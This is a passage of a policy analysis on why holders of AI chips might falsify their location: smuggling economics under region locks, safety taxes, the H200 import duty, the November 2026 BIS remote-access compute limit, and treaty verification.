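A smuggler who pays $550,000 for the server in the United States needs a buyer who will pay more. If V is $900,000, there is no such buyer once q passes 39%. If V is $3 million, q has to pass 82%. A lock that worked four times out of five would end the trade if Chinese buyers valued servers at American rents, but it might not at the prices of November 2026. Smuggling would become unprofitable at a somewhat lower q than these figures, because smugglers also have to pay brokers and may get caught.

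These limits assume that the buyer can't defeat the lock. If a buyer has a method that costs k per server and works with probability r, the most they will pay rises to

(1 − q)V + rqV − k

Suppose that V is $3 million and q is 95%. A method of defeating the lock that works half the time and costs $100,000 per server (an invented figure) would raise the buyer's limit from $150,000 to about $1.48 million, and smuggling would be profitable again. A lock weakens the motive to smuggle only while buyers expect it to be hard to defeat.

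A lock would also not affect chips built without one, such as those already in China. Those chips would probably become more valuable if all new chips had locks.

Throttling removes only part of the chip's value, depending on how the chip is used. If it removes a share d, a false location is worth up to qdV. With V at $900,000 and q at 80%, a company that trains large models might lose 90% of the value, so it would gain up to $648,000 per server by faking the location. A company that runs small models on single chips might lose only 10%, so it would gain up to $72,000. If defeating the check cost $100,000 per server, only the company training large models would try.

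A lock also shifts the lying from the reseller to the chip's user. When a check only reports location, the reseller needs the false signal but usually doesn't have the chip. The user has the chip, and the lock gives them a motive to fake its location. An operator with its own engineers can keep trying for as long as the chip is worth running, even after the reseller has closed.

### Why silence stops helping

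A user can avoid a check that only reports location by disconnecting the chip, but a region lock could disable a chip that didn't respond. Responding very slowly wouldn't help much either, because O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location if the timing can't rule that out. To keep the chip running, the user would need to send a false response quickly enough to be convincing.

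If a server needs an operating licence to run, a holder who stops answering location checks can use it only until the current licence expires. With month-long licences, that holder would keep about $25,000 of the server's $900,000 value. A holder who lied instead would have to get away with it at every renewal. If each monthly check had a 1% chance of exposing the lie, and the provider never issued another licence after that, the holder would have about a 70% chance of getting through three years of checks.

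A lock could instead let chips run unless someone had blocked them, as mobile networks do with stolen phones. An honest data centre with a network fault would then keep running, but so would a diverted chip that never answered, until somebody noticed it was missing and blocked it. Regulators would have to decide how many shutdowns of honest data centres they would accept in order to stop diverters whose chips don't answer.

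Holders don't have to lie about a chip's location if they can disable its lock. Someone who lies has to pass every location check, while disabling the lock may only have to work once per chip. The holder can then disconnect the chip, and the verifier can't tell whether it is broken, switched off or training a model in Shenzhen. O'Gara and colleagues list several possible targets, including the meter that counts the chip's work, the mechanism that slows it down and the memory that holds its identity and the provider's key. They think such controls would need strong protection against physical tampering, because the holder has the chip in hand and can take as long as they like.

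Whether an attack pays depends on how its cost grows with the number of chips. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes a Taiwanese case over the alleged smuggling of 74 servers worth roughly $40 million. A lock that worked 80% of the time would have put about $32 million of that value at risk. If finding a software flaw that unlocked every server had cost a hypothetical $5 million, it would have been well worth it. An attack that required a hypothetical $1 million of work on each server would have cost $74 million, more than the servers were worth. One example of adequate protection in Burga's draft rule is a feature that takes time or money to remove in proportion to the number of chips.

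Limits on connections between chips may be harder to protect in this way. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised chips could connect groups that the limit was supposed to keep apart. The holder would have to tamper with only a small share of the chips. If companies get better at training models across distant sites with slow connections, the limits will matter less even to those who obey them.

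Against a government, q could be low no matter how good the design is. Burga advises against exporting chips to China or Russia, even with these protections, because a determined state might get around any of them.

### Why lawful holders fear a lock

A company whose chips are where they should be has no reason to fake their location, but a lock could still shut the chips down by mistake. If a report-only check wrongly places a chip in China, the company has to answer some questions, but if a lock acts on the same error, the company loses about $1,400 a day in rent for each server with eight B300s. A one-day shutdown of a data centre with 1,000 such servers would cost up to $1.4 million. Other losses might be worse, for example if a customer's training run failed or a hospital relied on the service.

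Such errors could be common, because a strict timing test might fail many chips whose holders reported their locations truthfully. O'Gara and colleagues still list reducing false alarms as an open problem. A regulator could give holders a few weeks to correct a mistake before the lock took effect, but diverters would get that time too. Data centres that are cut off from the internet for security can't exchange timed messages with a landmark server, so they would need another way to prove where their chips were, such as an inspection.

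Hackers could exploit a lock without touching the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers might overwhelm landmark servers with traffic. If the system only reports locations, such an attack would leave a gap in the records. If chips shut down whenever nobody can confirm their location, the same attack could stop lawful data centres across a region. Attackers could also target a company that issues operating licences. If it couldn't renew them, its customers' chips would stop one after another. Longer licences would reduce this danger but give diverters more time to use the chips before they stop.

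US policy might also change, as it did when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and later introduced the five-country rule. That rule let owners keep chips already in Malaysia, but if the chips had been region-locked, a later administration could have switched them off by changing a list. Sharma treats this as a threat to national sovereignty, since a country's industries could come to depend on machines that a foreign government or company can stop.

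Most lawful buyers who worry about remote shutdown would probably pay less or buy elsewhere. If a Malaysian company sees a 5% chance that Washington will switch off a $900,000 server, it should pay $45,000 less for it or buy a slightly worse one without a lock. But some companies that already own locked servers might disable the lock as a precaution, and regulators would struggle to tell them from diverters. If the United States did forbid the chips in Malaysia, a company that had bought them legally would have the same reason as a smuggler to make them appear to be somewhere else.

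Some owners might welcome a lock they controlled, because it would make stolen chips worthless to the thief. NVIDIA similarly rejects the comparison with phones that owners can find or wipe remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them. But an optional lock would not prevent diversion, because a diverter would leave it off.

### The dispute over the H20

China's government officially voiced the fear of remote shutdown in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip and asked for documents about them. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had claimed that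 Nvidia's chips already had "mature tracking and location, and remote shutdown technologies".

Nvidia replied within days in English and Chinese that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that he also called proposals for built-in controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia was answering both Chinese officials who suspected that a kill switch existed and American politicians who might want one.

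Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Nvidia had said that its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if it had been able to keep selling the H20, and China wanted its companies to rely less on American chips. The regulator's claim that remote shutdown was "mature" is also hard to reconcile with research from the same year. O'Gara and colleagues called work on hardware licences for AI chips "nascent", though they agreed that some of the parts already existed. But an outsider can't easily prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions, so Nvidia's denial alone was unlikely to satisfy a government that distrusted the United States. Nvidia repeated the denial in December 2025 when it announced its monitoring software.

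It is unclear whether the fear has changed what anyone buys. China restricted H20 imports after the summons, but it had other reasons, including support for its own chipmakers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that analysts doubted in December 2025 whether Chinese authorities would let companies buy the H200, whose sale to China President Trump had just agreed to allow. Licensed H200s were held up, but accounts of the delay mention a dispute over the conditions of sale, not remote shutdown. China hasn't stopped buying from Nvidia altogether. According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026, more than a year after the summons.

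Among US allies, the worry has so far appeared more in commentary than in any well-known decision not to buy the chips. This could change if Congress took up Foster's licensing bill, because foreign buyers would then have an actual shutdown proposal to consider.

### Whether location checks lead to shutdown

Supporters of location checks answer that a check doesn't need to include shutdown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that software which only times a chip's replies can't change the chip's performance, so a chip would keep working even after someone moved it. The advocacy group also writes that the Chip Security Act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing (region locks).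 Manufacturers could still build kill switches, and a later law could require them.

The 2024 IAPS report supports the technical part of this answer. Brass and Aarne wrote that the mechanisms they discussed would not allow "any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", and they treated shutdown as a separate, later step. But when they listed the actions regulators could take against a chip in the wrong place, they put region locks that disable it completely first, followed by limits on some of its functions.

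O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could reliably locate chips and deactivate those in forbidden countries, it might let companies keep selling to third countries that it would otherwise restrict. Foster co-sponsors a bill that would only locate chips, but he plans another that would require a licence to run them. Critics therefore have good reason to see location checks as a possible first step towards shutdown, even though supporters are right about what a timed check can do. The safeguards Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026, described in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, include location software, visits to customers' sites and limits on sales, but not remote disabling.

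A diverter who expects a lock to come later might have reason to falsify a chip's location consistently from the first check, because a sudden change in response times can reveal a move. With the earlier figures, a false location worth $720,000 under a lock would be worth at most $144,000 today if the diverter saw a 20% chance that a lock would ever reach the chip. That chance is probably much lower for chips already sold, because the manufacturer would have to add the lock through an update, which a diverter could refuse to install.

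## Avoiding taxes meant to make chip users pay for safety risks

A region lock would stop a chip from running in a forbidden place, while a tax would let it run but could make using it there more expensive. IAPS mentions tax evasion as a motive in only one phrase of its 2024 report. No safety tax on chips is in force yet, so the only way to judge this motive is to reason from proposals and from taxes on other goods.

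### Charging for risks to other people

A negative externality is harm that an activity does to other people and that whoever causes it does not pay for. The economist Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920, used factory smoke as an example. The factory's owner pays for coal and wages but not for the neighbours' dirty air, and so has no financial reason to make less smoke. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax charges the owner for the damage. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), the rate should ideally equal the damage done by one more unit of the activity.

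Suppose a company expects to earn $100,000 from a training run that costs it $60,000. The run also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $50 billion, an expected cost of $50,000. The company can expect to make $40,000, but society as a whole, including the company, can expect to lose $10,000. A $50,000 tax would make the run unprofitable, so the company would cancel it.

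The $50,000 figure is the weak point. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, but they call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". If the tax is too low, companies could pay it and continue as before.

A flat tax per hour of computing may also fit this kind of risk badly. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, an online proposal to tax the data that companies use to train AI models, points out that a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one. But the first company to train a model more powerful than any before it creates a large new risk, and companies that catch up later add less. A flat tax would therefore undercharge the leader and overcharge the followers.

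Making computing more expensive might not make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who compete to build a dangerous technology and decide how much to spend on safety. In the model, when the developers are alike, a higher price for computing promotes safety only if performance grows faster with extra resources than safety does. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds that computing may benefit outsiders, for instance because experience making chips lowers the cost of later ones. If those benefits exceeded the risks, the right policy would be a subsidy.

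### What the proposals would tax

Most people who propose taxing AI are worried about jobs, public revenue or electricity bills. The best-known proposal is a compute tax, which Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* describes as a charge on every unit of the computation behind AI and robotics. O’Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, suggests taxing energy, chips or computing time so that governments can respond to economic disruption. Opponents address the same concerns. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calculates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before US tax revenue declined.

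A few proposals come closer to addressing safety risks. *Data Taxation* aims to slow progress towards human-level general AI. Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit the risks of very large models, because these taxes fall on the companies that gain most from building the models. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence*, proposes tax incentives to discourage particular harms, such as false statements by AI systems and copyright infringement.

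Liability law can also make companies pay for risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. It also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

A false chip location would reduce only some of these charges.

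| What the charge falls on | Proposed or discussed by | Would a false chip location reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | O’Neil | Yes, if the rate depends on where the chips are |
| Chip-hours or rented server time | O’Neil, Faivre and Cen | Yes, if the rate depends on where the chips run |
| AI services sold | Faivre and Cen | Probably not, because the rate would usually follow the customer |
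| Electricity and water | Faivre and Cen | Hardly, because the utility has a meter at the site |
| Training data | *Data Taxation* | Only if the rate depends on where the training happens |
| Unusually high profits | Faivre and Cen | Not directly, though a company could report the profits elsewhere |
| Harm or near-catastrophe | Weil | Rarely, because a court starts from the harm |

Virginia has come closest to taxing computing by location. Faivre and Cen report that its lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. If the owner of a data centre in Virginia falsely told the state that its chips were in Ohio, the power company would still measure the electricity they used. An electricity tax is therefore much harder to escape with a false location than a tax on chips or chip-hours, where the authorities may have only the owner's word.

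### When a false location would save tax

A false location saves tax only if the rate depends on place. For a tax on chip-hours, the yearly gain per chip is

yearly gain = (higher rate − lower rate) × hours used

Suppose, using invented figures, that one country taxes each chip $0.50 per hour of use, another charges $0.40, and a chip runs for 8,000 hours a year. The $0.10 difference is worth $800 a year per chip, or $8 million a year to a company with 10,000 chips.

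If both countries charged $0.50, a false location would save nothing. But the company would still owe $4,000 a year on each chip, which it could avoid by hiding the chip. It might leave the chip off the registry, report it as broken or understate the hours it ran. Even when the rates differ, hiding a chip saves $4,000, while falsifying its location saves $800.

A company would therefore prefer a false location mainly when it can't hide the chip, for example because the manufacturer has registered the sale. It would also prefer one if the other country had no such tax, because claiming the chip was there would save the full $4,000. So the motive is strongest when only one or a few countries have the tax. Faivre and Cen note that coordination between countries would reduce the incentive to move computing to places with lower taxes. It would also reduce the incentive to lie about where chips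 are.

Differences in tax rates between countries would probably come from politics more than from risk. If an AI accident could hurt people anywhere, a chip in Texas and a chip in Norway create roughly the same risk when they do the same work, so a purely corrective tax would charge the same for both. There could be exceptions, such as a higher rate where models are easier to steal, but the main reason for a gap would be that some governments had adopted the tax and others had not.

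Location checks would help enforce only part of such a tax, because they could show roughly where a chip is but not how many hours it worked. Measuring hours would require something like the meter that O'Gara and colleagues describe. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more basic doubt about using taxes against the worst risks by asking who would make a dangerous AI system pay if it started running itself.

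### Why a lawful company might move the chips first

The gain from lying about tax would be small next to a smuggler's profit. In July 2025, sellers in China were making at least $12,500 on each smuggled B200. Someone evading $800 a year in tax would need over 15 years to gain as much, and few AI chips stay useful for that long.

This comparison depends on the invented gap of $0.10 an hour, which is 1.4% of the $7.19 an hour that a B300 recently cost to rent in the United States. A gap of 20% of the rent would be worth about $11,500 per chip each year. No proposal described above sets a rate near that level for safety reasons, but a tax meant to change companies' behavior might have to be much higher than $0.10.

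The tax saving would also recur every year, so the company would have to keep repeating the lie in its tax returns and in any location checks. Smugglers can close their shell company after the sale, but a cloud company with customers, lenders and audited accounts can't do the same, and investigators can still examine its old returns.

Such a company has a lot to lose. If it rented out 10,000 B300s for 8,000 hours a year at $7.19 an hour, it would earn about $575 million. If getting caught cost it one month's revenue, or $48 million, on top of the tax it owed, the $8 million saving would be worth the risk only if the chance of being caught that year were below about 14%. Companies that fear losing their chip supply or bank loans would want that chance to be even lower.

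Moving openly avoids the tax without that danger. Faivre and Cen expect companies to "shop" for places with low taxes, and a company that has not yet built its data centre can do so at little extra cost. Moving installed chips costs more. One week offline would cost $1,208 in lost rent per B300, more than a year's saving at the $0.10 gap, so the move would save money only if the chip had several useful years left. Shipping and a new building would add to the cost.

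Export controls could make it more tempting to lie about where chips are. A company that wanted to move its chips to Malaysia for lower taxes might need a US licence under the November 2026 rule. If BIS refused, the company could not legally move the chips but could still claim that they were there. The false claim would then have to pass checks by both tax and export officials.

Researchers considered a similar motive before they turned to AI chips. IAPS reports that most methods for locating computers by timing came from work on cloud companies that might save money by moving customers' data abroad after promising to keep it in one country. IAPS puts such companies in its least determined class of adversary. That class is a reasonable starting point for tax evaders too, but a company saving $8 million a year could afford more than basic trickery.

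### What people do when taxes differ

For *The Micro-geography of Tax Avoidance* (2010), David Merriman studied how people respond when cigarette taxes differ between nearby places. He collected littered packs in and around Chicago and checked their tax stamps, which show where someone paid the tax. About three-quarters of the packs he found in Chicago had no Chicago stamp. Packs found farther from the border of a lower-tax area were more likely to have the local stamp.

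Studying littered packs doesn't rely on smokers to answer a survey honestly, but it can't show why a pack came from elsewhere. Some smokers had probably bought a pack on the way home from work, while others may have bought from smugglers. The study therefore shows that people respond strongly to a tax gap when the product is easy to carry, but not how many of them would make a false statement to an official. The comparison with chips is also weaker because cigarettes are much easier to move than a data centre.

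Diesel gives better evidence about false declarations. The United States taxes diesel for road vehicles but exempts nearly identical fuel for heating and farm machinery. A dealer could therefore buy fuel tax-free as heating oil and sell it to truck drivers. In October 1993, the government began requiring dye in untaxed diesel, so that inspectors could recognise it in a truck's tank. Justin Marion and Erich Muehlegger compared fuel sales before and after the change in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (2008).

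Sales of taxed diesel rose by 26%, and sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. If the whole rise came from fuel that dealers had previously misdeclared, about a fifth of taxable diesel had been going untaxed. The effect was larger in states with higher taxes, as would be expected if dealers were lying to avoid the tax.

The fuel case resembles a tax on chips, although the dealers lied about how the fuel would be used rather than where it was. The fuel was the same whether or not it was taxable, so officials had relied on paperwork, and evasion fell once dye let them check the fuel itself. The case also shows that many businesses in an ordinary, legal trade will make false declarations when they are unlikely to get caught. A location check could do for chips what dye did for fuel, although a chip's owner has more ways to interfere with a signal than a truck driver has to remove dye.

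### The 25% duty on H200s bound for China

The closest existing charge is the US government's 25% share of H200 sales to China, which President Trump announced in December 2025. The government collects it as a duty when the chips enter the United States, before they go on to China.

This roundabout method avoids two legal obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a 2018 law forbids fees for export licence applications. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said that Trump had first demanded half of Nvidia's profits from the sales and that its general counsel, Tim Teter, had objected. The administration then designed the import duty. Meeks criticizes the arrangement and was describing testimony from a closed hearing, but the published rules confirm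 how the duty works.

Because the licence rules require testing in the United States, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first, and the importer pays a duty of 25% of their value. Importers can often get a refund, called a drawback, when they re-export goods, but Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), rules out drawback for this duty.

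Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the duty applies to covered chips that pass through the United States on their way to other foreign customers, as well as to those bound for China. The duty covers only chips in two narrow bands of TPP and memory speed. Chips for several American uses are exempt, including US data centres, research and start-ups.

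The exemption gives importers a reason to lie about where chips will go. Falsely declaring that a hypothetical $30,000 chip is going to an American data centre would save $7,500, more than the $800-a-year tax gap would add up to over nine years. Under the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary must decide whether importers need to certify the chips' final use, though diverters already forge documents of this kind.

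A licensed seller could hardly tell this lie, because it has already told BIS that the chips are going to China. Smugglers already want to hide the export, and could also increase their profit by avoiding the duty. The duty may also tempt a company that plans to keep its chips in the US. Mayer Brown notes that a US data centre qualifies for the data centre exemption only if it has more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand for AI. The owner of a smaller site that fits none of the other exemptions could avoid the 25% duty by claiming that the chips were going to a larger site.

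The duty gives holders no reason to keep falsifying a chip's location after import, because customs collects it once and nobody recalculates it when the chip moves. According to Meeks's account in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Teter told Congress he knew of no checks by Nvidia on H200s after they reached China. Such checks might reveal diversion, but they would not change the duty owed.

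The proclamation justifies the charge by America's dependence on foreign chips and the need to build up domestic supply, not by safety risks. The rate does not depend on how dangerous the buyer's work is. Large American data centres pay nothing, even if they train the most powerful models, though a tax on the risks of AI would probably apply to them first.

For now, the duty is unlikely to raise much from China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia told investors on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Even if all of those had been H200s and customs had valued them at the sale price, the duty on them would have been about $600 million.

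## Avoiding reporting duties, thresholds and inspection

Some holders have a right to their chips but still want to avoid official scrutiny. They may have bought the chips with a licence, or before one was required, but scrutiny could lose them a customer or lead to an inspection. IAPS listed this motive last, as evading "other additional scrutiny". This motive became more concrete in November 2026, because US export rules for a foreign data centre now depend partly on who rents its chips.

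### Renting as an alternative to smuggling

A Chinese company can use B300s without owning them by renting servers in Malaysia and sending its data and programs there over the internet. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, Nvidia will service them, and nobody has to forge a shipping document. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) asks why anyone would divert chips to China when selling their computing power there appeared to be legal. According to industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

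Renting probably reduced the demand for smuggled chips but didn't end it. Epoch AI's large smuggling estimate covers years when renting was easy. Some users presumably didn't want to send their data abroad or depend on an operator who could cut them off.

BIS itself had encouraged the view that renting was lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court might therefore find that BIS lacked authority for part of the new rule. An operator who believes this can challenge the rule openly, without falsifying anything.

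### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP

Under the November 2026 rule, anyone who sends controlled chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The requirement applies worldwide and is separate from the licence for the five countries.

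The limit uses aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Dividing the limit by this figure gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, as National Law Review calculates.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
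|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 223 B300s would fill 28 servers, which cost $550,000 each in the United States, or about $15 million in total. Renting the chips out continuously at $7.19 per chip-hour would bring in roughly $14 million a year. An operator with a substantial Chinese business would therefore reach the limit quickly. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice as much each year without a licence.

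Only the computing power that restricted customers can use counts towards the limit. A data centre with 5,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the limit. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt, but the rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them.

The rule can also apply to an operator whose chips arrived legally. If it bought 1,000 H100s for Malaysian customers and later rents 800 of them to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until around 17 February 2027) to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

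### Making one cluster look like several

BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system through a physical or digital link. Suppose an operator has three sites in Malaysia and rents 300 H100s at each to Chinese companies, alongside a larger business with local customers. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP to restricted customers, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, BIS counts their combined 14.2 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence.

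The operator could actually separate the sites. It would lose little by doing so if its Chinese customers only run finished models, since each customer could work at one site. A customer that wants to train a large model across all 900 chips would lose much more. The operator then has reason to keep the sites connected but tell its suppliers they are separate, for example by presenting them as three unrelated businesses.

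A country-level location check would not expose this lie, because all 900 chips are in Malaysia. Even exact addresses would only confirm that there are three buildings. To find the link, an inspector would need to know how much data passes between the sites and whose work runs on which chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. One check they list for use is an audit of how much computing capacity a cloud company gives each customer. They rate it moderately effective but relatively invasive, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

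Location would matter more if all 900 chips were in one building in Johor and the operator claimed that 300 were in Kuala Lumpur. A timed check could expose that claim, but probably not a claim that the 300 chips were across town.

Under BIS's older test, chips need a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, so an operator could gain by making the data centre look bigger rather than smaller. For example, an operator that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to one Chinese company is below the 12,000,000 limit, but the company's share is 60%. If the operator could make 400 chips from elsewhere appear to be in the same data centre, the share would fall to 43%. A location check could help to catch this.

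Unconnected operators could each stay within the limit without lying. As the law firms describe the rule, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent data centres, and none of the data centres would need a licence under the new limit. This would suit a company running many copies of a finished model better than one wanting to train a new model. If the customer connected the ten sites itself, BIS might consider them linked, but the operators might not know about each other.

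### Questions about the customer's customers

An exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking who will use the chips. It has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether companies or people in restricted countries own or control them. BIS wants the screening to cover control as well as formal ownership so that Chinese companies can't avoid the limit by spinning off a subsidiary.

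Withholding information is riskier here than in a timed location check. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't give enough information, the exporter must resolve the warning sign or BIS will presume the exporter knew about the restricted use. A supplier that takes this seriously will stop the shipment. An operator that wants more chips then has to answer, and one over the limit has a motive to answer falsely.

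The operator may also unknowingly pass on a false answer. According to Holland & Knight, the limit covers computing power for a customer outside the restricted countries that is training advanced models for a Chinese company or supplying them to one. If a Singapore software company rents 800 H100s for such a project, the data centre needs to know about the company's client in Hangzhou. The software company has a reason to hide that client, even though the chips stay in the declared building.

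Avellar and Grunewald think that better customer checks can uncover hidden owners before a sale, but they don't consider these checks suitable for monitoring afterwards. They also suggest comparing customers' stated plans with their usual business. In September 2026 they wrote that cloud companies might need to make this comparison if the government regulated remote access, which it did two months later. They rate the comparison's effectiveness as low, and a company that already develops AI models would easily pass it.

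The limit does not apply if the data centre provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems and someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products or content to users. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content.

A company with a real recommender system could claim the exemption and also use the chips to train a language model. The exemption requires the system to be "exclusively used" for recommendations, so even occasional training of a language model should forfeit it. The chips would look the same to an inspector in the building, and a location check would confirm that they were in the right place. Only evidence of what the chips were computing could show that the company's report to BIS was false.

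No operator is publicly known to have disguised a linked cluster or misused this exemption. The rule is weeks old and existing data centres have until February 2027 to apply, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how common evasion will be.

### Reporting duties tied to size

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, or about 50,000 using 8-bit numbers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

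The order's threshold applied to machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them. A company with 40,000 H100s in each of three cities would not have had to report them as a cluster, even if it trained one model on all of them. The linked-site test in the 2026 rule is broader, and its computing power limit is under 1% of the order's.

Filing a report takes little effort, so few companies would lie just to avoid the paperwork. A company has more reason to lie if it expects the report to lead to a licence requirement, an inspection or questions from a competitor's government.

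Malaysia plans a reporting duty that would apply to much smaller data centres. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that applicants for new data centres would also have to name the operators and locations. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) adds that only chips under US export controls would have to be declared, and that the government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027.

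Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country since July 2025, but it does not require a licence to import them. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, Johari tells Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Export permits are hard to enforce if customs officials have no record of which chips arrived.

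Johari has also said that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later sent them abroad. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays Tom's Hardware's argument that working out the number of chips from electricity use alone is "virtually impossible". Electricity use can still expose an exaggerated chip count. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full load need 7 megawatts before cooling. If their supposed site draws only 1 megawatt, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else.

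A company that has secretly re-exported its chips would want to report more than it has on site, while an operator hiding business with Chinese customers might want to report fewer. Low electricity use could expose the first company, but high electricity use would be weaker evidence against the second, since it might have other machines in the building. Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for power they reserve but don't use, which would make an empty site more expensive to maintain as a front.

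### Secret sites under an international agreement

Governments could have similar motives if they agreed to limit AI development. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement that requires an independent safety auditor to approve the riskiest training runs in advance. No such agreement exists, but under one, a state might hide chips at an undeclared site and train a model there without approval.

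A government might also want chips to appear where they are not. If it secretly moved 10,000 chips out of a declared data centre, it would have to make that data centre look full. It might instead claim to have chips that do not exist, to make its AI programme seem stronger or to draw an enemy's attention away from a real site.

Nuclear inspections suggest that secret sites would be a greater problem than diversion from declared ones. Countries that give up nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, check the layout of buildings and install surveillance equipment. Baker found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria pursued nuclear weapons at secret facilities that the same safeguards failed to detect.

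After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments gave inspectors broader powers under agreements called Additional Protocols. Inspectors can visit some sites at 24 hours' notice and investigate suspected secret sites, often after a tip from an intelligence agency. Baker knows of no major failure of this stronger system, but it has hardly been tested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under it. Inspectors found uranium particles at three suspected Iranian sites.

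Chips would be harder to trace than nuclear material once they had been moved, because servers leave no radioactive dust. An inspector who arrived late might find only an empty hall with an oversized power connection. Satellites could probably find a huge data centre, but 758 H100s use only about half a megawatt before cooling and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. An agreement with a limit as low as the one in the BIS rule would therefore be much harder to verify from space than one that covered only the largest clusters.

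Published proposals offer more ways to check declared chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest matching serial numbers against a chip registry and watching sites with cameras that can detect tampering. They also discuss random return requests, in which officials pick chips from the registry and ask the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or other approved office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips are abroad would struggle to meet the deadline, although staff at the office would have to check for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

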